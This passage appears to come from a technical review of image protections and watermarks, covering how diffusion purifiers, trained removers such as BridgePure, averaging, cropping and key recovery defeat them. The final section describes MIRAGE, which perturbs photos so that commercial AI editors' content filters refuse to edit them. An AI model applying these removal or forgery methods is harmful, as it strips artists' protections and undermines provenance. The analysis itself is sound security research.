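A high percentage means the attack succeeded against UnGANable and Mist, while a low percentage means it succeeded against the other four schemes. DiffPure, the pixel-space purifier, serves as a comparison.

| Scheme | What the percentage counts | No attack | DiffPure | SD 1.5 | SDXL | SD 3 | FLUX | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Faces the GAN reproduces recognisably | 0% | 48.3% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 78.6% |
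| Mist | Imitations with the right style in the top three | 1.3% | – | – | – | – | 74.6% | – |
| SIREN | Tests that find the coating | 100% | 10.1% | 14.7% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.6% | – |
| PRC | Images detected, at 0.001% false alarms | 100% | 28.0% | 87.8% | 0% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 6.0% |
| VINE | Images detected, at 0.1% false alarms | 100% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 72.0% | 81.7% | 87.8% | – |
| Tree-Ring | Images detected, at 1% false alarms | 100% | – | – | – | – | 79.1% | 68.1% |

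The GPT-4o figures for UnGANable and PRC combine results from two models, because the researchers used GPT-4o only on images where an open model had failed. For PRC, they ran GPT-4o on the 100 hardest images left over from FLUX, and the detector then found the watermark in only one.

The rows use different scales. UnGANable starts at 0% because the researchers excluded faces it had failed to protect. The reported percentages are consistent with 234 faces remaining from the original 500, so UnGANable probably protected fewer than half. Gaussian smoothing recovered 63% of the protected faces, although *UnGANable* had described smoothing as only slightly effective.

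The Mist result comes from 19 paintings by Van Gogh. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the purified paintings and used the image-recognition model CLIP to sort the imitations into 40 styles. The correct style was among CLIP's top three for 74.6% of the imitations but came first for only 4.1%. The corresponding figures for INSIGHT, a specialised attack that uses a photograph of the protected picture as a guide, were 48.2% and 0.7%. Without a score for imitations of unprotected paintings, it is unclear how close 74.6% is to complete success.

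The detectors also use different standards. Each SIREN test examines 30 generated pictures together and requires extremely strong evidence. PRC's detector allows one false alarm in 100,000, a thousand times fewer than most of Gunn and colleagues' own tests allow. With a looser limit, it would have detected the watermark in more attacked images.

### Amplitude and the presence of a decoder

VINE withstood stronger treatment than Mist or UnGANable, even though it changes images the least. FLUX left 88% of VINE's watermarks detectable at a strength of 0.25, whereas a strength of 0.15 removed much of Mist's effect and 0.025 was enough to remove most of UnGANable's. Mist changes the paintings by a typical 13 grey levels, UnGANable changes faces by 6, and VINE changes photos by only 3.4, so amplitude did not determine which signals survived. This fits the idea that a signal with a trained decoder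 survives better than one without.

UnGANable's results are weaker evidence for this than they look. Its face images were only 256 by 256 pixels, so the researchers enlarged them with the Stable Diffusion Upscaler before denoising and shrank them again afterwards. This resizing may have removed some of the perturbation, especially since plain smoothing worked so well.

Watermarks with a decoder can also be lost. FLUX left PRC detectable in 98% of images at a strength of 0.05, 26% at 0.15 and 0.2% at 0.25. SIREN was almost entirely lost at 0.35, but its coating changes pixels by less than 3 levels and has to survive the training of a new model as well as the denoising.

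Increasing UnGANable's perturbation budget by 40% helped only a little. FLUX recovered 76.4% of the protected faces at the lowest of the three budgets and 72.5% at the highest. The percentages imply that the lowest budget initially protected about 195 of the 500 faces and the highest about 276. After denoising, about 46 faces (9% of the 500) were still protected at the lowest budget and about 76 (15%) at the highest.

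### Do more capable models remove more?

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger and more advanced models are better at removal. Among the open models in the table, Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the oldest and smallest and has the worst results. But FLUX, which has the most parameters, removes less than SDXL from PRC, VINE and SIREN.

SDXL also changes the pictures more. On PRC, its output had a PSNR of 24.0 dB against the watermarked images, compared with 28.0 dB for FLUX. When the researchers raised FLUX's strength to 0.25, it removed nearly every PRC watermark at 25.9 dB. On SIREN, both models removed every watermark, FLUX at 26.2 dB and SDXL at 22.0 dB. For these two schemes, FLUX can remove about as much as SDXL with less damage, which supports the researchers' conclusion. There is no similar comparison for VINE.

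They also conclude that models working in a latent space generally do better than DiffPure, which works on pixels. This clearly holds for UnGANable, where all four open models recovered more faces and stayed closer to the original photos. On PRC, FLUX and DiffPure are nearly tied at 25.8% and 28.0%, a difference of 11 images out of 500, although FLUX preserved the pictures much better. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did far worse than DiffPure on PRC and slightly worse on SIREN, and the two were almost equally ineffective on VINE.

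These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the latent space, because the DiffPure models were also older and were trained on narrower collections of images. For photos outside the face collection, DiffPure used an ImageNet model without the category labels that normally guide it. FLUX may have done better simply because it is a stronger generator.

The researchers also fine-tuned an SDXL-based model on 5,000 pairs of faces with and without UnGANable's perturbation. This raised the recovery rate from 63.7% to 69.7%, still below Stable Diffusion 3's rate without such training, and made the pictures less similar to the originals.

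### When people judged the results

Two further case studies compare the attack with noisy upscaling and with LightShed, a remover trained on protected pictures. The researchers protected 100 cat photos with Mist, purified them and used textual inversion, which teaches a diffusion model a new "word" from a few example pictures. Fifteen people then compared the resulting cat images with ones generated from unprotected photos.

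People found the cats from GPT-4o's purified photos more realistic than those from clean photos in about 82% of pairs. Perfect removal would only make the two equally realistic, so GPT-4o evidently improved the photos as well.

Mist was also a weak protection in this test. Cats generated from protected photos were noisier, but people found the clean versions more realistic in only 44% of pairs. After noisy upscaling, people preferred the clean versions in 85% of pairs, so the purifier may have done more harm than Mist, although it succeeded in Hönig and colleagues' study of art. The cat photos were small, and each comparison used only about 20 pairs, so the result is weak evidence about noisy upscaling in general.

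### A crop that defeats VINE

Of the schemes the researchers tested with all four open models, VINE withstood denoising best. But when they cropped 0.7% from each image, only a pixel or two along each edge, and enlarged the rest to its original size, detection fell from 100% to 6.6%.

Pleimling and colleagues found that VINE's changes are concentrated near the edges of the image. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) independently reported strong noise along the border and found that cropping to the centre made the watermark almost unrecoverable. Lu and colleagues had trained VINE to withstand blur, noise, compression, colour changes and editing, but not cropping.

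A decoder makes it possible to fix this weakness. *Made to Measure* (2026) describes a version that embeds the watermark three times, once across the whole image and once in each of two smaller squares at its centre. The decoder tries up to 133 possible crops until it finds a valid watermark, and it can locate the copies even after someone cuts away half the image. *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (2025) adds a second watermark that helps the detector undo rotations and changes of perspective. This raised detection of the Tree-Ring watermark after a 30-degree rotation from 1% to 99.8%.

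Misalignment probably harms protections much less than watermarks, so VINE's weakness at the edges is a poor predictor of how protections will fail. VINE's resistance to denoising may be more relevant. Pleimling and colleagues recommend that future protections also use low frequencies, as BlurGuard already does.

### Building the denoiser into the defence

The researchers tried to make UnGANable and SIREN resistant by including the denoiser when computing the perturbation. For UnGANable, they ran SDXL on the protected photo after each optimisation step. They tested this on 17 faces on which the original attack had succeeded. The attack still succeeded on 14, so the protection survived on 3, or about 18%. With so few faces, the true survival rate could plausibly be from 4% to 43%.

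The optimisation stopped making progress after about four steps, possibly because the denoiser erased most of each new perturbation before the next step could build on it. A stronger defence would calculate how each pixel change affects the denoiser's output and choose changes that survive. The experiment doesn't show whether such a defence would work, and the calculation would take a lot of memory, as AntiPure's developers found.

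When the researchers included FLUX in the training of SIREN's coating, detection fell from 99.1% to 0%. But they measured detection with an extractor trained without FLUX, which might have missed the new coating if it had a different form. The training loss also failed to settle, so the new coating may have been poor. The test is therefore weak evidence that a robust coating is impossible.

### Why the results may not extend to PhotoGuard

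None of the six schemes was tested as a protection against diffusion editing, which is PhotoGuard's purpose. Mist is the closest because it also attacks the encoder of a latent diffusion model, but the case studies tested it only as a protection against imitation. The results do suggest that a general-purpose model can weaken this type of perturbation without a specialised purifier.

The finding that latent-space models remove more than DiffPure is less likely to carry over to protections. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, a latent-space purifier removed none of PhotoGuard's protection, while pixel-space purifiers removed most of it. Denoising a photo is a kind of edit, so if PhotoGuard has made a model's encoder represent the photo as a gray rectangle, that model will have trouble denoising the photo too. The attacker would need a denoiser that the perturbation doesn't disrupt, and might then be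 able to use that model for the edit as well.

It is also uncertain whether the denoised photo would still be good enough to edit. FLUX's versions of the Van Gogh paintings had a PSNR of 19.6 dB against the unprotected originals. That is a typical change of 27 grey levels, about twice the change Mist had made. A change that large may be acceptable for imitating a style but not for forging a photo of a particular person. The faces in the UnGANable test stayed much closer to the originals, at 31.6 dB, but the denoising there was very light. A test on PhotoGuard would require editing the denoised photos and comparing the results with edits of unprotected photos put through the same denoiser.

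## Removers trained on examples, and the role of a secret key

Pleimling and colleagues' attack uses only the image it is cleaning. An attacker who also has examples of marked or protected images can learn what the added signal looks like and remove it more precisely. How much the attacker can learn from the examples depends largely on whether the signal involves a secret key.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

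In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. According to *Steganography Security* (2018), Furon and colleagues introduced the principle into data hiding in 2002. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) warns that if a watermark depends on a secret method instead of a key, anyone who learns the method can easily detect, remove or forge it.

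*On the Security of a Revised Fragile Watermarking Scheme* (2015) applies the standard attack models of cryptography to watermarks. The attacker may have only protected images, or may also have some of the originals. A more powerful attacker can choose any original and obtain its protected version. A secure scheme must withstand all these attackers, and also one who can submit protected images for checking.

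Many recent watermarks don't meet this standard. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, point out that neural watermarks such as TrustMark have no secret key. Their decoders first reduce an image to a list of L numbers, z, and then read the message from the signs of

Wz + b,

where W and b are the weights of the last layer. Suppose the owner keeps W and b secret, but the attacker can run the rest of the system. The attacker marks L + 1 images with known messages, computes z for each and solves the resulting linear equations for W and b. They can then read another user's message and add it to any image. Of the recent neural systems that Gesny and Giboulot discuss, only SynthID-Image's documentation mentions security at all.

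One proposed watermark uses a key to select a secret set of directions in the decoder's output. The message goes into those directions, and random values fill the others. The owner can read the message because they run the decoder and know the key.

A key doesn't help if it is too short. The T2SMark watermark has a 16-bit master key, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities (*Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026)). The key must also hide what an attacker needs. PRC's key hides the checks that its signs satisfy, but anyone who runs the diffusion process backwards can read the signs. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) concludes that one image is enough to start impersonating a PRC user.

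### Averaging out a repeated pattern

If a watermark adds the same pattern to every image, an attacker can estimate the pattern without knowing the key. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* averages n marked images and subtracts the average of n clean ones:

estimated pattern = (1/n) · (Σ marked images − Σ clean images).

If the clean images are the originals of the marked ones, their content cancels, and a single pair reveals a fixed pattern exactly. With unrelated clean images, the content cancels only gradually. If the value at a given pixel typically varies by 60 grey levels from photo to photo, then with 3,600 marked images and many more clean ones, the error in the estimate falls to about 60/√3,600, or 1 grey level. That is still half the amplitude of a faint watermark, which is why pairs are so useful.

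In the Tree-Ring experiment, the detector found every watermark before the attack, at a 1% false alarm rate. After the attacker subtracted the estimated pattern, the detector found between 8% and 14%, depending on how many images the attacker had averaged. Averaging five images lowered detection to 8%, but such a rough estimate also damages the picture. For most of the watermarks tested, the attacker needed more than about 50 pairs, or 100 unpaired images, to avoid visible traces.

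Averaging fails if the watermark adapts to each image. For HiDDeN, the average over pairs approached zero, leaving almost nothing to subtract, and the decoder still read over 95% of the message bits correctly. Using several keys also weakens the attack. When the attacker's collection contained three different Tree-Ring patterns, the detector's AUROC after the attack rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7. If the three patterns are equally common, the average contains each at a third of its strength, so subtracting it removes only a third of the pattern in any one image. With a separate key for every image, averaging would remove almost nothing.

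Making a watermark more robust can make it easier to find. *Robust Watermarks Leak* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that robust watermarks repeat their information so heavily that an ordinary image-recognition network responds to it. The paper's attack needs only one marked image. It selects the network features that seem to respond to the watermark and alters the image to disrupt them.

### Protection tools as a source of pairs

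A gradient-based protection is computed separately for each photo, so averaging protected photos should reveal little about it unless many people share the same perturbation, as with the tiger perturbation from *Universal Image Immunization*. Pairs of original and protected photos are more informative, and an attacker can make as many as they like by running a public protection tool on photos they choose.

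Keeping a protection tool's code secret doesn't prevent attackers from training a remover on examples. Glaze's developers declined to give Hönig and colleagues a version with adjustable settings, but the finished program is free to use, and an attacker needs only its output. With a keyed watermark, an attacker who makes training pairs with their own key learns little about the pattern that somebody else's key produces. Protection tools have no key, so the attacker's pairs show the same kind of perturbation that everyone else's protected photos contain.

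The attacker's estimate of the perturbation also doesn't need to be exact. There is no detector to pick up a faint remainder, so a network that subtracts most of the perturbation should be enough.

### LightShed

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on examples they made with public tools. *GLEAN* (2024) had already tried to isolate and remove Glaze's perturbations directly. Foerster and colleagues also tested Nightshade, another tool by Glaze's developers, which alters pictures of, say, dogs so that a model trained on them associates the word "dog" with cats.

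Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how LightShed works. An autoencoder learns to suppress the picture's content and output only the perturbation, δ̂. LightShed then computes the entropy of δ̂, a measure of how varied its values are:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A blank output has an entropy of zero. If H exceeds a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the estimate:

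cleaned picture = protected picture − δ̂.

LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. Foerster and colleagues report that it also removed the perturbations effectively, and that a single model can detect perturbations from several tools. But the 99.98% measures detection, which is easier than removal because a network can detect a perturbation from a few traces, whereas removing it requires estimating its value at nearly every pixel.

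Martin and colleagues used LightShed to investigate why these perturbations are recognisable, and found that those of Glaze and Nightshade have a regular structure that follows the content of the picture. Adapting to the content protects a watermark from averaging, but a neural network can learn how the perturbation depends on the picture. Applying both tools to the same picture made the protection easier to detect, so adding a second protection may help the attacker.

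The user study by Pleimling and colleagues is evidence against LightShed's ability to restore images. They cleaned Mist-protected cat photos with a network that LightShed's developers had trained for Mist. On every question about quality and realism, participants preferred cats generated from unprotected photos to cats generated from the cleaned photos in over 85% of pairs. On every question about realism and content, participants preferred cats generated from photos cleaned by GPT-4o to cats generated from photos cleaned by LightShed in at least 87% of pairs.

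Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed failed to remove Mist, but LightShed may have damaged the photos instead. Mist alone had made no significant difference to the cats, so the photos LightShed processed gave worse results than photos with Mist left in place. The researchers had also enlarged the original photos from 256 to 512 pixels with a generative upscaler, which may have made them unlike the pictures LightShed was trained on. The study is too small to distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a remover trained on pairs can fail on pictures outside its original tests.

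### BridgePure

In *BridgePure* (2025, first published in 2024), Wang, Lu and colleagues ask how few pairs of unprotected and protected images an attacker needs. Their attacker has a few unprotected works by the artist, perhaps from before the artist started using protection, and runs them through the public protection tool to make the pairs.

They use the pairs to train a diffusion bridge, a diffusion model that learns to turn one given picture into another. Here it learns to turn the protected version into the original. The protected picture guides every step, so the bridge can preserve details that DiffPure would redraw.

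To test BridgePure on art, Wang and colleagues protected 20 paintings by one contemporary artist with Glaze 2.1 or Mist. They trained BridgePure on 1,000 pairs made from random 512-pixel squares of just 5 or 10 other paintings by the artist. They then used it to purify the 20 protected paintings and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. The model's imitations no longer showed the patterns that either protection had caused, even though Glaze's developers had designed version 2.1 to resist earlier attacks.

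In example pictures, GrIDPure and noisy upscaling left visible patterns in the paintings. PDM-Pure removed these patterns about as well as BridgePure but smoothed away sharp brushstrokes, which matter when imitating a style. The researchers judged these results by eye on one artist's work, so the comparison shows that a handful of pairs can be enough, but not how often they are.

BridgePure was tested more thoroughly on "unlearnable examples", perturbations meant to make pictures useless for training a classifier. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on two standard collections of tiny pictures, CIFAR-10 with 10 categories and CIFAR-100 with 100. Except in the first row, each figure is an average over nine protections.

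| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.0% | 74.3% |
| Protected | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Protected, plus 500 unprotected pictures | 49.3% | 24.0% |
| Protected, purified using 500 pairs | 91.9% | 70.3% |
| Protected, plus 4,000 unprotected pictures | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Protected, purified using 4,000 pairs | 93.7% | 73.4% |

An attacker with 500 unprotected pictures gains much more by running them through the protection tool than by adding them to the training set, so most of the benefit comes from learning about the protection rather than from the extra clean data. The purified results look slightly better than they should, because Wang and colleagues report the best of four settings for each protection. They also computed some of the perturbations on the protected pictures and the attacker's pictures together, which a real attacker could not do. Three variants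 without this advantage gave similar results with 4,000 pairs.

None of these experiments tests editing, but the same approach should apply to PhotoGuard because its code is public and an attacker can protect any number of photos with it. BridgePure removed Mist from the paintings, and Mist, like PhotoGuard, attacks the encoder of a latent diffusion model.

### Breaking one protection to break another

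Switching to a tool the remover hadn't been trained on gave the paintings little protection. A bridge trained on Mist effectively purified pictures protected by Glaze, and one trained on Glaze removed much of Mist's effect. The attacker didn't need the same artist's work either, since a bridge trained on paintings by Claude Monet also removed both protections from the contemporary artist's pictures.

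Transfer was much weaker for classifiers. When Wang and colleagues trained the bridge on CIFAR-100 and purified CIFAR-10, accuracy exceeded 90% for the two protections with the most regular patterns but stayed below 80% for the other seven. Transfer between different protections was also limited. Glaze and Mist may be easier to remove with each other's pairs because both target Stable Diffusion's encoder.

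Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, study a related problem, attacks on classifiers that purify their input. They computed perturbations with a budget of 4/255 to defeat one diffusion purifier, then tried them on eight other purifiers, including JPEG and DiffPure. On average, 80.4% of the attacks still made the classifier give a wrong answer.

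For image protection, this result may favour the defender. Here the photo's owner adds the perturbation, so a perturbation that survives one purifier might survive several. But the attack only had to cause a wrong label, which is easier than ruining an edit, and Zhao and colleagues' attempt to make protections survive DiffPure failed. The study doesn't test whether breaking one image protection helps to break another, so BridgePure's paintings are the more relevant evidence.

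### Could a protection use a key?

Wang and colleagues suggest adding secret parameters or random seeds to protection tools, so that an attacker can't reproduce exactly what the tool did to someone else's photo. For example, a seed could choose a different target latent for every photo. This would make it harder to learn one fixed pattern, but the attacker could run the tool with many seeds and train a remover on all the results.

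Wang and colleagues tested a simple form of randomisation by applying one of five protections at random to each CIFAR-10 picture. Classifiers trained on the mixture reached 61.6% accuracy before any purification, so mixing itself had removed much of the protection. BridgePure then restored accuracy to 93.1% with 500 pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn that switching randomly among defences may not help if they share a weakness.

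A watermark's pattern can be almost entirely random because the detector has the key. An editor has no key and is hardly disturbed by random noise, so a protection's seed can choose only among patterns that disrupt the encoder. The seed could make precise subtraction difficult if these patterns are numerous and very different, but a remover can learn them together if they all look alike. Even if the patterns are very different, the seed wouldn't stop GrIDPure or noisy upscaling, which work without knowledge of the pattern.

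A secret key could work if the editing model were retrained to respond to it, as in schemes that use a trigger. But attackers could switch to an unmodified model. If the developer published the retrained model's weights, attackers could also study them and might recover the trigger.

Wang and colleagues also recommend restricting who can make pairs. They would offer protection only as an online service, require proof that the user owns the artwork, and register each artist's style to a single user. This would limit access to new tools, but anyone can still run PhotoGuard, and people who have already downloaded Glaze can keep using it. The transfer from Mist to Glaze suggests that pairs from an unrestricted tool could help an attacker remove a restricted tool's perturbations.

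## Editing models the protection was not designed for

BridgePure's attacker has to collect examples and train a remover. Opening the protected photo in an editor the defender didn't plan for is easier, and people may do this without knowing the photo is protected.

Watermarks have no close equivalent of this failure, because their owners choose the detector.

### How a different model can erase the perturbation

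In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), Zhao and colleagues point out that changing the model has different consequences for classifiers and editors. When an adversarial example fails to fool a second classifier, the perturbation is still in the image. An editor, however, produces a new image, which may no longer contain the perturbation.

Suppose a defender computes δ against editor A, and someone passes the photo through a model with encoder E_B and decoder D_B. If δ hardly affects this second encoder, then

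E_B(x + δ) ≈ E_B(x), and so D_B(E_B(x + δ)) ≈ D_B(E_B(x)).

The output is nearly the same as what the second model would have made from the clean photo, so even editor A can now edit it normally. A model that copied every pixel exactly would copy the perturbation too, but the second model compresses the photo into a latent with far fewer values, which it has learned to use for features common in photographs.

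Zhao and colleagues built two purifiers on this idea. VAE-Trans stays within the Stable Diffusion family and retrains only the encoder. It adds random noise η to ordinary photos and trains a new encoder Ẽ to give them the latents that the original encoder E gives the clean versions:

minimise ‖Ẽ(x + η) − E(x)‖².

The original decoder then turns the corrected latent back into a photo.

EditorClean uses FLUX.1 Fill, a 12-billion-parameter inpainting model. It is a diffusion transformer, a newer type of denoising network than the U-Net in early versions of Stable Diffusion. The model receives an image with the noisy photo in the left half and fills in the right half with a noise-free version. Training on about 2,000 public photos took four hours on one consumer graphics card. Before cleaning a protected photo, EditorClean adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels if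 pixel values run from 0 to 1. Neither purifier needs examples of protected images.

### Six protections and 2,100 edits

Zhao and colleagues' main test used all 2,100 edits in DiffusionGuard's benchmark, which pairs every image and instruction with five masks. They computed six protections against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255. One was AdvPaint, which disrupts the attention layers of inpainting models. They then edited the photos with the same model and with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

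The table gives the PSNR in decibels between these edits and edits of the clean photos. A higher value means less protection. The purifier columns are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Protection | No purifier, SD 1.5 | No purifier, SD 2.0 | JPEG | GrIDPure | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 15.1 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 13.9 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
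| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 14.2 | 16.3 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 14.2 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| SDS | 16.0 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 19.1 |
| None (clean photo) | – | – | 22.2 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 19.6 |

EditorClean raised the PSNR by roughly 3 to 6 dB and lowered the FID by about 50 to 70%. The FID fell from 70 to 34 for PhotoGuard and from 79 to 21 for AdvPaint. The results on Stable Diffusion 2.0 were similar.

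The bottom row, for clean photos, is a control that several earlier experiments lacked. For every protection, GrIDPure scores within about half a decibel of its score on clean photos, so it removes most of the measurable protection. The remaining difference from an untouched photo is mainly damage that GrIDPure does to any picture. JPEG does little damage but leaves much more of the protection in place. EditorClean beats GrIDPure by 3 dB on clean photos and by 1.4 to 2.9 dB on protected ones, so its lead may come entirely from damaging photos less. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lead partly to architecture, because they describe GrIDPure as using the same model family as the editors, but GrIDPure as originally published uses a pixel-space model.

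Comparison with the control also shows that a larger budget helps some protections survive purification. At 8/255, all six protections scored between 19.4 and 19.7 dB after EditorClean, about the same as clean photos. At 16/255, AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard still had almost no effect after cleaning, but PhotoGuard and Mist kept about 2 dB of theirs. An attacker can recover part of those 2 dB by adding more noise before cleaning, which raised both scores to 18.3 dB.

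### Which changes of model matter

Switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0 barely weakened the protections, and four of the six disrupted edits slightly more on the newer model. The two versions have closely related encoders, so an attacker who switches to a newer version isn't necessarily using a very different encoder.

To test a larger change, Zhao and colleagues computed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist against Step1X-Edit, which is also a diffusion transformer. EditorClean again removed much of their effect, lowering PhotoGuard's FID from 118 to 57 and Mist's from 124 to 52. So one transformer can clean up a perturbation computed for another. But EditorClean also adds noise and has learned to remove it, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of changing the model. Testing a protection computed against FLUX.1 Fill itself would show how much the mismatch between models contributes.

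Without any purification, five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, edited photos protected against Stable Diffusion 1.5 about as well as clean ones. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures. *MIRAGE* reports success rates for 148 photos protected using an open FLUX.2 model as the surrogate. PhotoGuard's two versions stopped between 2% and 13% of edits by GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. TDAE, a protection designed to transfer between models, stopped 7% to 14%. These figures may overstate the protection, because a vision-language model judged whether each edit had failed, and editors sometimes misinterpret instructions for clean photos too.

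Some protections transfer between research models. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists five, including BlurGuard, whose developers report effects on editors with a different architecture. However, all the protections tested in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* tended to do worse on a transformer-based editor than on U-Net ones.

Protection transfers more easily between editing models that share an encoder. Guo and colleagues compute their protection, SRIM, against the encoder of an editor family, without using the network that generates the edit. The defender still doesn't know how much the editor will shrink the photo before editing it. If the perturbation resembles independent noise, shrinking each side by a factor of s leaves 1/s² of its power, so an amplitude of 10 grey levels falls to 2.5 when s = 4. In one of their tests,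 shrinking photos to a third of their width and height reduced the perturbation's effect on edits, measured by LPIPS, from 0.157 to 0.044.

SRIM therefore looks for the perturbation whose weakest result is as strong as possible:

maximise over δ the minimum over s of D_s(δ),

where D_s is the relative shift of the latent after shrinking by s. Each optimisation step works on the scale where protection is currently weakest. On the FLUX.2 editors, SRIM's worst-case effect was 2.3 to 2.4 times that of the strongest earlier protection. This covers an unknown image size within a known family, but an attacker who chooses a model with a different encoder is outside its scope.

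### Do protected photos give better edits?

A protection may also fail on the model it was designed for. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) edited protected and clean photos with Stable Diffusion 1.5, without purifying them first. They then measured how well each edit matched its prompt, using CLIP-S and PAC-S++, two neural scores that compare a picture with a text.

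The tests used two prompts for each photo protected by PhotoGuard, one close to the original caption and one far from it. For example, if the caption described a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the close prompt described a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, and the far prompt described two cats on a couch. Other tests had the model change the style of photos and artworks. The table shows how often the edit of the protected image matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the clean image.

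| Protection and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, close prompt | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard, far prompt | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard, change of style | 78% | 68% |
| Mist, change of style | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze, change of style | 54% | 57% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that perturbations often help the person making the edit. They suggest that a perturbation makes the latent noisier, which gives the prompt more influence over the result. Replacing PhotoGuard's perturbation with random noise of 5 grey levels also improved the average match between the result and the prompt.

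If a perturbation had no effect on prompt matching, the share would be about 50%, and the lowest values in the table are close to that. The collection used for the caption prompts has over 8,000 photos, so 54% would be too far from 50% to be chance, but it still means that the protected version matched the prompt better only slightly more often than the unprotected one. The shares also don't measure how large the improvements were. The results for style changes with PhotoGuard are much stronger evidence of improvement.

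Better scores may not mean a more useful edit for a forger, though, because neither score measures whether the edit keeps the person or scene in the original photo. An edit that replaced the girl with two cats on a couch would match the far prompt perfectly. PhotoGuard is meant to hide the photo's content from the model, so a better match to the prompt could be a sign that it worked. The earlier results from *PREEMPT* are consistent with this, because PhotoGuard made edits much less similar to the originals. In DiffusionGuard's inpainting tests, however, where the face stays fixed, PhotoGuard made edits follow the prompt less well. Tang and colleagues' result is a good reason not to count a changed edit as a failed one, but it doesn't show that protection generally helps forgers.

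### SPIN and unknown instructions

The defender also has to guess what instruction the editing model will be given. Gu and colleagues designed SPIN for models that follow written instructions, and tested whether a perturbation computed for one instruction also disrupts edits made with others.

SPIN runs the editor for only its first steps and creates four slightly different continuations by adding random noise. From each continuation z_t, it predicts the finished latent in a single step. For a model that estimates noise, this prediction is

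ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − α) · n̂) / √α,

where n̂ is the estimated noise and α is the share of the signal's power left at that step. SPIN then adjusts the perturbation to make the four predictions differ as much as possible, on average, from the latent of a normal edit. This avoids backpropagating through the whole editing process, so protecting a photo takes 16 seconds on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 311 for PhotoGuard's diffusion version. Using four continuations instead of one made the protection more effective on new instructions.

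The test used 500 images, a budget of 8/255 and six instructions per image, one of which was used to compute the perturbation. The table shows the share of edits that SPIN's two vision-language judges both counted as failures. SIFM is a competing method that disrupts the editor's intermediate features.

| Protection | SD 3, original instruction | SD 3, new instructions | InstructPix2Pix, original instruction | InstructPix2Pix, new instructions |
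|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 58% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| AdvDM | 84% | 68% | 85% | 82% |
| SIFM | 82% | 69% | 91% | 85% |
| SPIN | 90% | 85% | 94% | 91% |

SPIN leads in every column and is also harder to see than PhotoGuard, at 35.4 dB against 31.7 dB for the protected photos. But Gu and colleagues don't report how often edits of unprotected photos fail, and PhotoGuard's results suggest that they often do. PhotoGuard's encoder version doesn't use an instruction, yet its success rate on Stable Diffusion 3 rises from 58% to 67% with the new instructions, even though it changed those edits slightly less as measured by PSNR. The new instructions were probably harder for the editor to follow even without protection. SPIN's lead over the other methods is therefore better evidence than its success rates of 85% and 91%.

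SPIN has to run the editor to compute the perturbation, and Gu and colleagues do not test the protected photos on a different editor. Their results therefore cover unknown instructions but not an unknown editing model. They also do not test whether the protection survives compression or purification.

### Triggering a commercial editor's safety filter

*MIRAGE* targets the content filter in commercial editors rather than the generative model. It perturbs an ordinary photo so that the filter classifies it as prohibited. The filter checks uploaded images before any editing, so a refusal blocks the edit whatever the instruction.

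The defender can't inspect these filters, so MIRAGE uses eight open models as substitutes. Most of them are image-recognition models that turn pictures into lists of numbers called embeddings. The target set T contains five images and three texts representing sexually explicit content. For each embedding model Fᵢ, MIRAGE computes the average similarity between the photo and the targets,

φᵢ(x + δ) = average over y in T of cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(y)),

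and looks for the δ that maximises the sum over all the models. It works on both the whole photo and small patches, and it applies crops, blur, resizing and JPEG during the optimisation. A photo of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

With a budget of 16/255, MIRAGE stopped 100% of edits by GPT-Image-2, 88.5% by Gemini and 94% by Grok. The next table covers a subset of 48 photos of people, which all three services refused to edit before any attack. It shows how often the services still refused after an attacker processed the photos.

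| Attack | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated screenshot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Square crop, contrast change and sharpening | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| Denoising with a local FLUX.2 model | 56.2% | 64.6% | 78% |
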